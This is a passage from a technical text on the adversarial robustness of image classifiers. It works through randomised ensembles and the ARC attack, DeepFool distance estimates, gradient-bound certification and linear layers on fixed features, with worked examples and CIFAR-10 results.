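A defender can also use a randomised ensemble, which picks one of several classifiers at random, with fixed probabilities, for each input. The attacker may know all the members but not which one will be picked. Robust accuracy is therefore an expected value over this random choice. If a perturbation fools one of two equally likely members, the ensemble classifies the perturbed input correctly half of the time.

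Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that some randomised classifier can outperform any fixed one. They reported that theirs had 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with 42% for a single network trained against attacks. They adapted projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest and pulls it back whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget. Because the classifier picks one of its members at random, the adapted attack used the loss averaged over them.

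Dbouk and Shanbhag show what goes wrong, using linear members. With the logistic loss, the gradient of the average loss is

−y Σ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ,

where αᵢ is the probability of picking member i and λᵢ is the probability which that member assigns to the wrong label. The attack therefore moves as though it faced one linear classifier with weights Σ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ, and the ensemble may contain no such classifier.

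In their example, two equally likely members have opposite weights and the same positive bias. For instance, the weights could be (2, −1, 2) and (−2, 1, −2), with both biases equal to 4 and a point with true label +1 at the origin. Both members give this point a score of 4. A step of length 2.67 along (2, −1, 2) raises the first score to 12 and lowers the second to −4, so accuracy falls to 50%. But at the origin both members assign the same probability to the wrong label, so the two terms of the average gradient cancel and the attack never moves. The same happens at any starting point perpendicular to the weights.

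A random start would usually avoid this problem, because it slightly favours one member and the gradient then moves the perturbation further in the same direction. Perpendicular weights cause a problem that random starts do not solve. Suppose one member's score is the first feature, the other's is the second, and the point is (1, 1) with true label +1, so its distance to each boundary is 1. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.2, the average loss is largest when both features fall by 0.85, which leaves both scores at 0.15 and fools neither member. The perturbation (−1.2, 0) fools the first member but has a lower average loss, so the attack moves away from it.

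Checking the members one at a time avoids both problems. If any perturbation within the budget fools a correct member, that member's distance ζ is below the budget, and its own best perturbation, scaled to the budget, will fool it. Dbouk and Shanbhag base their attack, ARC, on this fact. ARC takes the members in order of probability, adds each one's best direction to the current perturbation, rescales the result to the budget, and keeps it if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. They prove that if the members are linear and all label the point correctly, ARC finds a fooling perturbation whenever one exists within the budget.

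ARC may not find the most damaging perturbation. One example is an ensemble that uses the two classifiers from the start of this section with equal probability, under a perturbation budget of 1.45. A perturbation of length 1.41 brings both scores to zero, so extending it to 1.45 fools both classifiers and reduces accuracy to zero. In its single pass, ARC first finds a perturbation that fools only the first classifier, then replaces it with one that fools only the second, which leaves accuracy at 50%.

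For neural networks, ARC uses gradients in place of weights and loses its guarantee, but it still found far more successful perturbations than the averaged attack. The results below are for two-member ensembles that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained in 2022 using Pinot and colleagues' method, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The three networks are convolutional, and ResNet-20 is the smallest.

| Network | Single network trained against attacks | Ensemble, averaged attack | Ensemble, ARC |
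|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Ten random restarts made the averaged attack slightly weaker on ResNet-20, with a measured robust accuracy of 63.0%. This fits the example with perpendicular weights, in which a higher average loss can mean a less successful attack. The single networks were tested with ordinary projected gradient descent, not ARC, so the first and last columns are not strictly comparable. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of picking each member and measured the results with ARC, the best choice in every case was to use the first member alone.

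### When random choice does help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out when a random choice between two members is worthwhile. Let η₁ and η₂ be the members' robust errors. Let P be the share of points at which the attacker can fool either member but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. A random choice gives a lower robust error than the better member if and only if

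P > |η₁ − η₂|.

In that case the best policy is to pick each member half the time, and the robust error is (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. Otherwise the best policy is always to use the better member. The theorem holds for any classifiers and any bounded set of perturbations.

At the example point, choosing between the two linear classifiers at random beats the better single classifier only when the ℓ2 budget is between 1.33 and 1.41. In that range, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation, so random choice gives 50% accuracy while either classifier alone gives zero. Between 1 and 1.33, the attacker can fool only the second classifier, so always using the first is safe and random choice gives 50%. Above 1.41, one perturbation fools both classifiers and random choice gains nothing.

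The theorem also explains why the earlier ensembles failed. Pinot and colleagues' method trains the second network only on perturbations made for the first, and Dbouk and Shanbhag report that an attacker can then fool the second network at every point. The ResNet-20 ensemble used its first member about 90% of the time. The attacker can fool that member on at least 54.3% of points, and there the ensemble is right at most 10% of the time. On the remaining points the attacker fools the second member, and the ensemble is right at most 90% of the time. Its average accuracy under attack therefore cannot exceed 46.5%, so it could not have been the reported 61.1%, regardless of the attack used to test it.

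A random ensemble does help when its members are better matched. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five ResNet-20 networks in sequence, each against attacks on the ensemble so far. Under ARC, with the same budget as before, choosing among the five at random gave a robust accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 42.0% for one network. Five networks trained separately from different random starting weights reached 45.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on the new training method. With four members, running one randomly chosen network per input gave about the same robust accuracy as running all four and combining their outputs (46.4% and 46.3%).

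These gains are small compared with what the theory allows. The robust error of an ensemble cannot be below the smallest value of η_k/k, where η_k is the k-th lowest robust error among its members. If five networks each had a robust error of 58% and no perturbation fooled two of them, the ensemble's error could be as low as 11.6%. The measured error was 52.6% because most perturbations transfer between networks, and the error could be higher under a stronger attack than ARC.

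That caution applies to other defences that combine several outputs. One of these, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combines a network's internal features at several noisy image resolutions, rather than picking a member at random. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They corrected an earlier version of their report, in which a bug had made the perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed.

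Randomness may not be essential to a randomised defence. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) studies classifiers that add random noise to the input and proves that fixing enough noise draws in advance will, with high probability, give a deterministic classifier whose loss under attack is closely related to that of the randomised one.

### Replacing the weights with a gradient

For a neural network with two classes, the gradient of the score at the input, ∇f(x), takes the place of w. The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes, and for small δ,

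f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

Putting this into the distance formula gives an estimate,

ζ ≈ y f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖*.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the estimate repeatedly. It computes the score and its gradient at the current point, takes the shortest ℓ2 step that would bring the score to zero if it were linear, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. This is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. With more than two classes, DeepFool treats the difference between the current class's score and each other class's score as a separate linear classifier, and steps towards the boundary with the smallest estimated distance.

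The final perturbation fools the network, so its length is an upper limit on the true distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that does so. The one-step estimate is weaker still, because the true distance can be larger or smaller than it.

| Score and point | One-step estimate | True ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, f = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 1 at (2, 1, 1) | 1.33 | 1.33 |
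| x₁² − 2 at x₁ = 3 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| 2 − x₁ − 4x₂² at (0, 0) | 2 | 0.70 |
| tanh(f), with f and the point from the first row | 248 | 1.33 |

In the second row, the score falls more slowly as the point approaches the boundary, so the first step stops short of it. Repeating the step corrects this, and three steps cover almost all of the distance of 1.59.

Repeating the estimate does not correct the third row. At the origin, x₂ has no first-order effect on the score, so the gradient is (−1, 0) and x₂ appears neutral. DeepFool moves straight to (2, 0), reaches the boundary, and returns a perturbation of length about 2. Curvature in x₂ brings another part of the boundary much closer, but the gradient at the origin does not reflect this. A tester who relied on the estimate would think the point was nearly three times as safe as it is.

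The last row passes the running example's score through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. The labels and the boundary stay the same, but at a score of 4 the curve is almost flat, so the gradient nearly vanishes. The estimate divides by that gradient and comes out 186 times too large. DeepFool would take the whole step of 248 and stop because the label had changed. If the original weights and bias were ten times larger, the score before tanh would be 40, and ordinary computer arithmetic would round the gradient to zero. The gradient would then give no direction for the perturbation, although the exact distance would still be 1.33. It is sensible to use the score before any such squeezing, because the estimate from that score is exact in this example.

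Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with other attacks because the true distances were unknown. On GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the best ℓ∞ direction for the gradient of the loss, averaged 4.7%. This exaggerates the difference, because the sign method is designed for ℓ∞ but was measured in ℓ2, and it used one step size for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. An earlier, slower search gives a fairer comparison. It averaged 2.4% on one CIFAR-10 network, against DeepFool's 2.3%, and 3.9% on another, against 3.0%.

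Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compare attacks that search for the smallest fooling perturbation. They point out that each attack still gives only an upper limit on the true distance, and that different attacks, or different settings of one attack, can return different perturbations for the same input. They therefore run a pool of attacks, keep the shortest perturbation found for each input, and grade each attack by how close it comes to these shortest results. Even if an attack gets a perfect grade, a shorter perturbation may exist that the whole pool missed.

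A one-step estimate also leaves out much of the search that stronger attacks perform. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, which Scionis and colleagues would count as two queries. Their smallest combination of attacks uses up to 4,000 queries, and in ℓ2 it did at least as well as AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 12 of 13 defended networks. They also found that the ranking of defences depends heavily on the budget. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in ℓ2 when the budget changed from the usual one, so an error in the estimated distances could easily reverse a comparison.

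### Restoring a guarantee by bounding the gradient

The estimate fails because the gradient can change between x and the boundary. A limit on how large it can become anywhere nearby is enough to recover a guarantee. By the mean value theorem, some point z on the straight line between x and x + δ satisfies

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∇f(z)·δ.

If the dual norm of the gradient is at most L everywhere within distance r of x, then Hölder's inequality limits the change in score to L times the size of δ. No perturbation of size r or less can fool the classifier if

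L r < y f(x).

For a linear classifier, the gradient is w everywhere, so L = ‖w‖* and the condition becomes r < ζ. For any other classifier, the guaranteed radius may be well below the true distance, because we calculate it as if the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, L, continued all the way to the boundary.

For example, the score 2 − x₁ − 4x₂² has gradient (−1, −8x₂), whose length is at most √(1 + 64r²) within distance r of the origin. At the origin, the condition holds for every r below 0.49. The true distance to the boundary is 0.70, so the guaranteed distance is about 30% too short, but every perturbation within it is safe. The estimate of 2 would wrongly count some dangerous perturbations as safe.

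Limiting the gradient's length over a smaller neighbourhood can give a larger guaranteed radius. In the tanh example, the gradient's length is largest at the boundary, where it reaches 3. Using L = 3 guarantees a radius of only 0.33, a quarter of the true distance. But within 0.96 of the input, the gradient's length stays below about 1.04, and the guaranteed radius rises to 0.96.

In these examples the largest gradient is easy to calculate. In a network with millions of weights, finding it exactly is usually impractical, so a tester has to use a provable upper bound instead. Sampling the gradient at random nearby points doesn't give such a bound, because the steepest point may lie between them. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024), a survey, describes a certified bound as a guarantee that the prediction stays constant throughout a set around the input, often an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball. It notes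 that most methods are designed for one network structure and rely on rough approximations such as bounding boxes. Randomised smoothing avoids the calculation, but it certifies a different classifier from the original.

### A linear layer on a fixed network

Many systems keep an existing network fixed and train only a linear classifier on its output. If φ(x) denotes the features that the network computes from the input x, and u and c are the weights and bias of the linear layer, then the score is u·φ(x) + c. The criterion and everything the earlier sections derived from it, including the distance formula, apply exactly to the features, with u in place of w and the change in the features, η, in place of δ. Two linear layers that separate the same training features share the max-margin direction. An engineer who stores features in compressed form can use the test to check whether rounding errors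 could change a label.

An attacker who can alter only the original input may be unable to produce the feature change that would fool the layer. For example, if the network outputs only values of zero or more, no input can make a feature negative. A small change to an image may also cause a large change in its features, so the distance in feature space does not set a minimum size for the change to the input. The tester can still get an exact answer for a particular altered input by running it through the network and applying the criterion to the resulting η.

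In the running example, let the fixed part compute two features, x₁ + x₃ and x₂, and let the linear layer have weights (2, −1) and bias −1. The score is the same as before, and at x = (2, 1, 1) the features are (3, 1). The ℓ2 distance in feature space is 4/√5, or 1.79, while the distance in input space is still 1.33. Now multiply the first feature by 10 and divide its weight by 10. Every input keeps its score, but the feature distance rises to 3.92. Using that number as the input's safety margin would overstate the margin almost threefold.

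To find a safe radius for the input, the tester divides the feature distance by K, an upper limit on how far the features can move per unit of change in the input. In the first version, K is √2 and the radius is 1.26, just below the true 1.33. After the rescaling, K is 10√2 and the radius shrinks to 0.28, although the classifier as a whole has not changed. The radius shrinks because the tester limits the two parts separately. K is set by the largest possible movement of the features, which is now along the first feature, where the linear layer has a weight of only 0.2.
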